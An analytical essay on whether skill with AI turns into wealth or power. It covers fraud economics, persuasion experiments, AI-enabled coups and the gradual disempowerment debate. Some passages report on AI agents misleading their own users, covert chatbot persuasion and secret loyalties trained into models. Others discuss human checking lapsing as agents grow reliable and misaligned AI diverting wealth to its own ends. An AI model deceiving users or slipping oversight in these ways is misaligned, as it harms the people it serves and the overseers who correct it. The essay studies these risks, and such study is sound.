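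The types have changed in a way that fits cheaper conversation. Losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams, in which the victim believes in a false opportunity, relationship or seller, rose 35% to £437 million. Losses from scams that redirect a payment meant for someone genuine have fallen from over half of authorised payment fraud in 2020 to under a quarter. ("Authorised" means that the victim sends the money, unlike fraud in which a criminal uses a stolen card.)

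Bank controls are another possible explanation. Checking the name on an account can expose a redirected payment, but it does little to stop people who trust the scammer from paying. Investment and romance scams can also go undiscovered for years, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began much earlier, perhaps before capable AI was widely available.

### Whose skill matters

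Human editing barely raised the click rate of AI-generated phishing emails in a study by Heiding and colleagues, which is some evidence against the idea that AI skill makes some fraudsters far more successful than others. The researchers spent an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds checking and editing each message sent to one group. The click rate was only 2 percentage points higher than for unedited messages, a difference of less than one person in a group of 25. They concluded that such checks were already becoming redundant.

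Skill mattered more when the researchers built the system. They put a lot of work into its instructions, but they only had to do it once, and a less skilled person could then have run the system. A criminal developer could likewise sell a tool to hundreds of offenders who know little about AI. The developer would profit from skill in much the same way as the founder who turned personal methods into workflows for employees, and would depend on owning something others need.

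The data firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write in the foreword to UK Finance's report that AI lowers barriers for criminals and lets them expand quickly. Both firms sell fraud detection, and they don't say how many offenders previously lacked the skills to commit fraud. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while the industry's count of successful authorised frauds rose by 7%. The two figures cover different institutions, but we'd expect a gap in this direction if fraudsters were contacting less promising targets, or if banks were stopping more of the attempts.

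Education or technical skill may not be enough to protect potential victims. More than a quarter of the participants in the phishing study worked or studied in technology and computer science, and over half of the participants who received a tailored email clicked the link. About 40% of the survey answers from people who got AI-written emails mentioned personal details as a reason for trusting the message, compared with none for the ordinary email. People who relied on bad spelling and generic greetings to spot scams now have fewer of these signs to look for.

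The most useful thing for a potential victim to know is probably how to check a request, for example by calling the bank on the number printed on the card. This works whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and it takes no skill with AI. When Heiding and colleagues asked models how to answer a suspicious email, the models recommended checking through a second channel. A potential victim can therefore get good advice from an AI, but someone who fully trusts the sender has no reason to ask for it.

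### How much money moves, and to whom

Fraud losses are small compared with ordinary income. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and US companies make more than $3 trillion in profits. The $893 million in losses linked to AI is less than 0.01% of wages. Even the $148 billion estimate for all online crime is less than 1.5% of wages and less than 5% of profits. A modest shift of income from workers to owners of capital would move more money than all reported AI-enabled fraud.

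A small total can still make a few people very rich. If 100 ringleaders had shared the $893 million equally, each would have received $8.9 million before costs. If a different fraudster had been behind each complaint, the average would have been about $40,000. Official figures cover victims and losses, not the number of fraudsters, so they don't show how widely the money was spread.

In the largest type of fraud, the organisers seem to gain the most. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributes these largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to talk to the targets. The organisers take the proceeds, so these workers keep almost none of the gains from their skill with AI, however good they become. If AI replaced them, fewer people might suffer forced labour, but the organisers could keep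 even more of the money because they would no longer have to house and guard a workforce. Their advantage comes from controlling premises, workers and ways to launder money, which is closer to ownership than to AI skill.

Cheaper attempts could also spread the proceeds among more offenders. Herley calculates that if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. Those failures would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt, enough to put many newcomers out of business, but only $50 at $0.05 per attempt. More fraudsters would then compete for the same victims, and people who receive dozens of approaches may become harder to fool.

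Scale also helps established groups because they can spread the cost of a tool over more victims and have more data on who pays. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, shows that concentration and new entry can coexist. The ten most reported variants accounted for 57% of the ransomware incidents reported to the FBI in 2025 and about half of the losses, but 63 new variants also appeared that year. Several gangs can use the same variant, so these shares measure the concentration of software better than the concentration of money.

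Criminal wealth is also harder to keep and use openly than a founder's shares. A criminal has to hide where the money came from and may lose it to the police, rivals or money launderers. Fraud can therefore meet the condition that skilled people keep the gains, but it often fails the next condition, that the gains become lasting wealth or influence.

### What AI defences can do

Models that write scams can also help catch them. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 381 emails, and it detected 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. Surprisingly, it caught every phishing email written by human experts but only 81% of the everyday ones taken from online databases.

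Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that a filter is safe to use. With no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 15%. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance. For someone who received 990 legitimate emails and 10 phishing emails, the filter would wrongly flag about 50 legitimate ones.

Banks can stop a fraud after the victim has missed the warning signs. UK Finance reports that its members blocked 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, or £1.68 billion. That rate doesn't cover authorised payments, which are harder to stop because the customer wants them to go through. The adapted version of Herley's model shows what a 70% rate would achieve if banks managed it there too:

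| Situation | Cost per contact | Chance of success | Required share of viable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversation | $5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Automated conversation | $0.05 | 10% | 0.025% |
| Automated, with 70% of payments blocked | $0.05 | 3% | 0.083% |
| Automated, with 99% of payments blocked | $0.05 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

If banks block 70% of payments to scammers, they save most of the victims' money, but scammers can still profit from targeting groups in which very few people would fall for the scam. When scammers' costs fall a hundredfold, banks would have to block 99% of payments to make these groups unprofitable again, because the scammers' success rate must also fall a hundredfold.

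Raising the cost of contact can deter fraud better. If identity checks on advertisers or new accounts raised that cost from $0.05 to $1.05 per person, the required share would rise from 0.025% to 0.525%. This assumes the fraudster pays the extra dollar for each person contacted. If one fake account reached 10,000 people, the check would add only a hundredth of a cent per person, so such checks need to be combined with limits on how many strangers a new account can reach.

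Wasting scammers' time may become less effective. Herley suggested deliberately using false positives, people who reply but never pay, to make fraud unprofitable. An hour of pointless conversation uses up an hour of a human scammer's working time, but if a model handles the conversation, the scammer pays only to run the model.

### Who pays for the losses

Refunds reduce the harm to victims without taking anything from the fraudster. British banks have to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, and UK Finance reports that they repaid 88% of the losses covered by the rules in their first year. The consumer group Which? notes that the rules don't cover transfers within the same bank or international transfers. Across all authorised fraud in 2025, victims lost £576.4 million and got back £354.3 million, or 61%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

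If a bank refunds a £1,000 loss, the fraudster still has £1,000, and the bank's owners or other customers bear the cost. Refunds prevent fraud only indirectly, by giving banks more reason to question suspicious transfers, and customers who expect a refund may take less care. Authorised losses rose by 19% in 2025, when refunds were mandatory all year, but they might have risen further without the rules.

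UK Finance argues that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and that technology and telecoms companies should contribute. The argument has some merit, although banks would save money if those companies did. About 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17% through telecoms, where banks have little chance to intervene. In a trial with one large platform, sharing the banks' intelligence helped detect 30% more fraudulent adverts. A platform that had to pay part of each loss would have a stronger reason to look for such adverts, though it might also turn away small, honest sellers who struggle to prove who they are.

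## Influence inside organisations and in politics

AI skill can lead to power even where pass-through is low. If a council official uses AI to write the draft budget and colleagues only comment on it, the official gains influence without a pay rise. Money can also come without influence, as when a successful fraudster gets rich but has no say over collective decisions.

### Small teams that do a department's work

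Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports hearing the same story from executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank. In almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. These teams quickly finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, and intrude on the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. Mollick writes that this has set off "brutal political infighting".

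These are executives' impressions, not measurements, and the claimed gains are far larger than those in the experiments described earlier. The teams may also have had unusually able members, large AI budgets or a powerful sponsor, so AI skill may not explain their results.

A team that can do another department's work doesn't automatically gain that department's authority. With AI tools, a team can draft a contract in an hour, but the legal department can still refuse to approve it. The team gains authority only if the firm lets it skip that approval or gives it the legal department's budget, and infighting within the firm may be about those decisions.

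In two studies of older technologies, technical skill gave people influence only while others lacked it. In the 1960s, the sociologist Michel Crozier described French tobacco factories where maintenance workers had great influence because only they could repair the machines. They protected this influence by keeping their knowledge to themselves. In 1986, Stephen Barley published a study of two American hospitals that had installed the same type of scanner. Technicians gained more independence from doctors in one hospital than in the other, partly because the hospitals differed in who already knew how to use the machine.

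Agents could also shift authority by accident. Mollick writes that when they need input, they return to whoever started the task, even if someone else should decide. People who start many tasks could therefore end up making their colleagues' decisions. But when Google researchers placed an agent on more than 20 teams for five months, it often took minor problems to senior staff, which would push decisions upwards instead.

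A firm could measure these effects by introducing AI agents one department at a time and recording who controls budgets, whose objections stop projects and who gets promoted. Comparing people of equal seniority but different AI skill would help to separate the effect of skill from that of rank.

### AI against expert persuaders

People can gain political influence by changing other people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something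 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

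AI was also better at raising money. It increased the amount people donated from a £1 bonus by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children.

The political effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey, typically about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

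### Skill, model or audience

These experiments compared AI with people who weren't using it, so they don't measure differences in skill at using AI. The researchers wrote the AI's instructions, based on strategies that had worked in earlier studies. Anyone can copy such instructions, and a poor speaker who did could probably out-persuade a champion debater who wrote every message without AI. In the Spanish debating competition, by contrast, students had to present the AI's material themselves, and the stronger students gained more.

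AI's lead seems to come largely from the speed and length of its replies. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Users need no special skill to get a model to produce many claims quickly.

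*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, varied the AI's instructions. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument sharply reduced its effect. None of the other variations made a credible difference, including one that roughly halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third. This suggests that clever instructions may add little beyond telling the AI to use evidence. It also casts some doubt on whether making more claims always persuades more people.

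Choosing the right strategy may still take skill. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations full of information change opinions well but are less effective at getting people to take political action. A campaigner who wants signatures or donations may therefore need to give an AI tool different instructions from one who wants to change minds.

The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. To find out how much the user contributes, researchers would have to ask many people to write persuasion instructions for the same model, as Imas, Lee and Misra did for bargaining.

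### Getting people to listen

People have to hear an argument to be persuaded by it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

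Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open conversation raised it with everyone, so the gap doesn't show that secrecy weakens arguments. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

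Campaigns face the same difficulty. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI chatbot, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. If such a campaign texts a million people, 17,000 reply. Suppose the conversations change the minds of 10% of those who reply:

1,000,000 × 1.7% × 10% = 1,700 people

Instructions that were 20% more persuasive would win over another 340 people, but doubling the response rate would win over another 1,700. If opinions faded as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, where 14% of the AI's effect remained, about 240 of the original 1,700 people would still hold their new view ten months later. Even 1,700 votes could decide a very close election, unless the other side ran a similar campaign.

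Companies can also gain influence from owning AI tools rather than from skill in using them. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has a large audience. If it covertly shifted opinion by 1 percentage point among 50 million voters, it would change 500,000 minds, far more than the text campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone can use the best models, the companies that supply them could gain influence by deciding which positions those models will generate arguments for.

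Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion has worked in real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The polling error is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement isn't a personal conversation. The low response rate is more informative, although it comes from a single campaign.

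### Leaders who need fewer people

AI could also give leaders power without their having to persuade anyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. If enough of them refuse, an attempt to seize power fails. A leader who could replace these people with AI would need far less cooperation.

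An illegal order is generally more likely to be carried out when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 obey is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people are needed, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people's decisions are not independent, because one refusal may encourage others, and fear may make everyone obey.

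Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, including military ones. A few people could also gain exclusive access to the best AI for tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Inside organisations and in politics, power over AI comes mostly from office or access. A president can order the army to adopt a system, and the head of an AI company can use models that nobody outside has. An ordinary subscriber can't do these things, even with more AI skill than either of them. Skill matters most for giving a model a secret loyalty, because someone has to train the loyalty in without being caught. But that takes expertise in building AI and access to the training process, and skill at prompting can't replace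 either. A leader without that expertise can hire someone who has it, though that person could refuse or reveal the plan.

The argument assumes that AI can replace enough of the people a leader relies on. A leader will still need people to use force until robots and drones can do most of the work of soldiers and police. People also run the power stations and data centres that AI depends on. Rival institutions may have capable AI too. A system trained to obey the law could also refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened official.

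The Forethought report's main remedies also concern access and loyalty. They include sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions, checking models for secret loyalties, and having AI refuse to help with coups. Teaching the public to use AI would do little to stop a president with a loyal AI army, though it might help journalists and courts notice what was happening.

### Cheap expertise for challengers

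AI can also help people who have little power. Sharp and colleagues expect that widely available agents could help citizens and grassroots groups draft policy proposals and run campaigns. Agents could also fill in forms and claim benefits for people who struggle with bureaucracy. But wealthy people could use better agents to get more from the same public services, and well-funded groups could flood a public consultation with responses. A small group with one good agent would have a better chance if officials looked for new arguments rather than counting responses, since counting would let the side with the most agents win.

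Some candidates with poor prospects already use campaign chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, who used AI to text voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than a small team of volunteers. They probably help a challenger most when the incumbent doesn't use them, since an incumbent can buy the same service and usually has more money to spend on it.

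### What AI money bought in the midterms

People who had already grown rich from AI also tried to gain political influence by funding campaigns in the midterms. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups opposed to strict AI regulation, entered three competitive general-election races for Congress and lost them all. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

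Overall win rates can hide such losses, because campaign groups often support candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign group, boasted of a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the group had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

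It would be easy to conclude that voters rejected AI money, but there are other explanations:

- **The other side spent more.** Groups that favoured stricter rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side.
- **AI money was on both sides.** Anthropic gave $40 million to the organisation behind Public First, a network that supports AI safety rules.
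- **Party mattered a great deal.** Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and all three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans. All four of the Public First Democrats that Gage lists won, while four of its five Republicans lost.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of opposition to the industry, because voters weren't choosing between parties. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But they may have been worried about electricity bills or noise rather than the power of AI companies.

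The industry still has influence after losing elections because it can lobby the winners. Leading the Future also has more than $20 million left and says it is working towards 2028. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Lawmakers may fear AI money too, in which case it could affect votes in Congress without being spent, though the defeats of 2026 have probably made them less afraid of it.

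## What unequal skill means for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could cause humans as a whole to lose power, even if no AI system tries to seize it. If this is right, people who direct AI well could be gaining a larger share of human influence while the total shrinks.

### The argument

Institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Employers pay wages because they can't get the work done otherwise. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run public services, so they have a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Culture has depended on people too, since beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

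AI could remove this need. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, employers have no reason to pay a person for it, and people lose their wages and their say in how firms work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship, so ideas could spread without benefiting their human audience. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI officials and soldiers could ignore its citizens more safely. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers, are a partial precedent.

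Many people might prefer to keep humans involved, but they would lose ground to competitors who didn't. A company that waits a day for a manager's approval loses business to one whose AI decides in a second, and armies face the same pressure from their rivals.

Losses in the economy, culture and politics would also reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to fund campaigns or newspapers, so laws may come to favour AI companies and make it easier to replace more workers. AI-made culture could persuade people that the change is natural or even good. The process could become practically impossible to reverse, because people who objected late would have no labour, taxes or military service left to withhold.

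### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, he argues that the most convincing versions of this scenario either rely on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers or users don't want, or end with power concentrated among humans. He guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite a technical solution to alignment.

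Davidson argues that humans as a group can lose their wages without losing their income. Suppose an economy pays $60 of every $100 as wages and $40 to owners of capital. If AI replaced all the workers, the human owners would receive the whole $100, and people without assets would get none of it. If AI systems earned wages, he thinks competition between cheap copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

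Davidson also expects humans with money to keep control of culture, because they decide what to buy. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished. In politics, aligned AI could truthfully warn the leaders of the countries and companies ahead in AI that they were losing control. There are few such countries and companies, so their leaders could agree on a response, and they would also have time to act if the loss of control were gradual.

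Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI may not be bad, since an aligned system might carry out people's wishes better than they could. Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggesting that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret it. But aristocrats lost influence to other people, who had much the same needs.

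### Replies on property, culture and institutions

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that shares protect their owners only while a state enforces property rights, so people who lived on capital income would depend more heavily on the state. A co-author explained that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

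These replies show how most people, but not everyone, could lose their economic security. Another commenter pointed out that the rules that keep ordinary people out of the best investments also keep out most AI systems. The gains would then go to people who can legally make those investments and have AI advisers, concentrating power among them.

Another argument is that property rights would survive. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes letting AI systems own property so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. If AI systems began taking property from humans, each system would have to fear being next. He also argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that AI systems would come to rely on the property system and so wouldn't want to undermine it. The fear of being next would be weaker if AI systems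 trusted one another to take property only from humans. The proposal would also let AI systems build up wealth, so humans could keep everything they own and still hold a shrinking share of the total.

Kulveit argued that people's preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of it also shapes what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. The co-author answered that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most clickable content, and that such shareholders would have little reason to care how it affected readers.

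Another commenter doubted that producing most of the content would be enough. If pro-human groups funded 1% of the AI systems making content, those systems' content might be about as engaging as what the other 99% made, because there may be a limit to how engaging content can get. People could then choose whichever message they preferred.

The reply about institutions challenges Davidson more directly, because it concerns the people at the top. Kulveit thinks the heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the institution, human leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to a president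 personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. One commenter objected that British kings lost much of their power through violence. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne. That history looks more like an open takeover than an unnoticed drift, although it does show that rulers can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

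Leaders might also give up power knowingly. In a reply, one of the paper's authors imagined someone agreeing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and to let AI take over afterwards. If enough rivals made such deals, others would have to follow to stay competitive. Davidson answered that this still relied on misalignment, since the person could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The author responded that AI with the best safeguards may perform much worse, so competitors may not use it even if it exists.

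Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how AI that serves its owner faithfully compares with other AI. If it is nearly as cheap, fast and capable, Davidson is probably right that some humans would stay in control. If it is much slower or less capable, competition could make owners give it up.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has more trouble describing how the last owners would lose out. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a reader asked for more concrete scenarios. A co-author replied that shareholders can already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in theirs. The reader answered that companies still largely serve their shareholders, and asked how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Owners can still receive a company's profits when they no longer know what decisions it is making.

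### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people would fight back. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. They also mention revolt only briefly and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution.

Workers have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. The United States, China and the European Union also have such different institutions that the same process is unlikely to unfold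 everywhere.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to their expectations about advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. For example, if enough voters believed AI was about to take their jobs, they could elect a government that stopped companies from building it.

These precedents show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI could change that. Resistance would therefore have the best chance while people are still needed. The votes against data centres in the 2026 midterms are some evidence that resistance has begun in time, though voters may have had other concerns. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario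 for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

Jedlička's broader criticism is that such scenarios treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic and drags society along. Kulveit rejects "complete technological determinism" in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where he discusses a blog post by the AI company Mechanize. He thinks humanity could become coordinated enough to choose which technologies to develop. So he doesn't regard disempowerment as inevitable, but his argument doesn't include the account of social conflict that Jedlička finds missing.

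### Skilled users as a stage

Kulveit, Davidson and Jedlička write about workers, owners, officials and AI developers, but not about people who are unusually good at directing AI, so we can only infer what their arguments imply for skilled users. Skilled users may be a stage in the process, replacing other people before AI replaces them.

This requires three things. A skilled user with agents must be able to do the work of many people. AI must later become good enough at setting goals and checking output that it doesn't need the user. And by then, skilled users must not have acquired assets or positions that outlast the advantage their skill gave them.

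In an invented example, an accountancy firm employs 100 people. The ten who are best at directing agents take over everyone else's work, and the other 90 lose their jobs. Three years later, the owner's AI can direct the agents itself, so the remaining ten lose their jobs too, while the owner still receives the profits.

Mollick's reports of teams of two or three people doing work that used to take dozens are some evidence for the first step, but these are executives' impressions. Employment of young Americans has also fallen in occupations where AI can do much of the work, though this doesn't show that skilled users took their jobs. The second step has begun, since Claude Fable 5 can already divide work among subagents. But AI still has to find out what people want, and harder tasks may keep human guidance valuable.

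The third step is the weakest because a skilled employee may lose the whole advantage of that skill when AI learns to direct the work, while a skilled founder can keep the company. This possibility describes employees much better than owners. It would be wrong if human guidance kept improving the results of each new generation of models by as much on tasks hard enough that success is uncertain. It would also be wrong if most skilled users had turned their gains into lasting wealth before their work lost its value.

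If it is right, the order in which people lose their jobs could weaken the resistance that Jedlička expects. When the 90 accountants go on strike, the ten skilled users can keep the firm running, and may have good reason to, since they expect to benefit. By the time their own jobs are at risk, a strike by ten people would achieve little. Skilled users might instead join what Jedlička calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI's expansion. But some might change sides once they realised they were next, and they would know better than most how the systems worked.

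### Skilled users as a counterexample

If some people gain power by directing AI well and then keep that power, humans as a whole have not lost power. This is a counterexample to gradual disempowerment only if their AI does what they want, their legal rights still give them real control, and competition does not force them to hand that control over.

Davidson makes most of the case for this, but his argument is about people who own capital or hold high office. Skilled users belong to that group only if they have turned their skill into ownership or office, as some founders have. Most skilled employees probably haven't, given how little pay has risen for Danish workers who use chatbots heavily. If capital became even more powerful after AGI, people who already owned it would be better placed than people who were only good at prompting.

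A counterexample of this kind would refute the claim that everyone loses power, but most people could still lose it. If 1,000 people controlled an economy run by AI, billions of others could have no wages, no influence over culture and a government that didn't need them. Davidson considers this version of the argument much more convincing. Nobody would have to plan a coup, because ordinary markets and politics could reduce the influence of everyone except the owners of AI.

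Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the 1,000 are really in control. A shareholder list shows who has the right to decide, but not whose decisions have any effect. One test is what happens when an owner wants something the organisation would not do by default. Suppose a chief executive orders a company to stop letting agents set its prices. If the company complies and stays in business, the chief executive has real control. If nobody remembers how to set prices, or rivals take all the customers within a month, the chief executive's authority is closer to the king's authority over taxes.

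The counterexample would not hold if owners who understood the consequences regularly failed such tests, however rich they were. If they usually passed, that would cast doubt on Kulveit's claim that formal and real power diverge, at least for those owners.

### Getting results and keeping control

A person can be good at getting results from AI but bad at keeping control of it. Getting results means getting output that customers, employers or markets reward. Keeping control means noticing when AI does something the person wouldn't approve of on reflection, and being able to stop or reverse it. AI skill, as defined at the start, includes both, because it includes checking and correcting the output.

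On a small task, getting a better result and staying in control of it usually go together. Someone who catches a wrong figure in a report improves the report and also stays in charge of what it says. But as agents become more reliable and take on more work, checking can stop being worthwhile.

Suppose a manager's agents make 100 decisions a week and get 10% of them wrong. Each mistake costs $100, and checking a decision takes five minutes of the manager's time, worth $5. A check saves $10 on average, so the manager checks everything and catches all ten mistakes. A few years later, better agents make 100,000 decisions a week and get only 0.1% wrong. A check now saves ten cents on average and still costs $5, so the manager stops checking.

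| | Earlier agents | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 100 | 100,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average saving from a check | $10 | $0.10 |
| Decisions the manager checks | 100 | 0 |
| Mistakes nobody notices | 0 | 100 |

The manager now gets far more done, with a lower rate of mistakes. But 100 mistakes a week go unnoticed instead of none, and the manager is losing practice at finding them. This is a good bargain if every mistake really costs $100, but a bad one if some mistakes do lasting harm that doesn't show up in the profits, such as agents slowly moving the firm's contracts to suppliers the owner would not have chosen.

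A similar gap between results and control appeared in two of the experiments described earlier. Students whose agent edited their code finished a better website but understood it less well. Agents in Pan and colleagues' negotiation games sometimes misled their own users, whether or not they won more.

People may not need to do the checking themselves. The manager could use a second AI to examine all 100,000 decisions and report the worrying ones, much as company directors rely on auditors. That preserves control only if the second system is honest and looks for the right things, which again depends on alignment. Davidson also considers whether companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. He thinks this would probably be limited, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may well carry over to other subjects.

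### Skilled users as an accelerator

The most worrying possibility is that competition rewards people for giving up control to AI. The users who delegate most would then get the best results and seem the most skilled. Others would copy them or fall behind, and humans' overall influence would shrink faster than if everyone used AI equally well.

Davidson comes closest to this in trying to build the strongest version of the gradual disempowerment argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing groups of countries, with AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. Cautious people use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they become a shrinking minority. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a little value and diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends. Davidson considers this story coherent but unlikely. He doesn't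 discuss differences in skill, so the claim that the people who delegate most would look like the most skilled users is an inference.

A milder version shows how the process could work. Suppose cautious people hold 90% of all wealth and earn 7% a year. Heavy delegators hold the other 10%, and their AI earns 12% a year. But each year the AI diverts 2% of the delegators' wealth to projects that no human wants, and those projects also grow at 12% a year.

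| Share of all wealth | At the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious people | 90% | 78% | 48% |
| Heavy delegators | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Projects no human wants | 0% | 7% | 33% |

After 50 years, delegating has nearly doubled the delegators' share, but humans as a whole have lost a third of all wealth. Each delegator has a reason to continue, because one who went back to 7% would fall behind the others.

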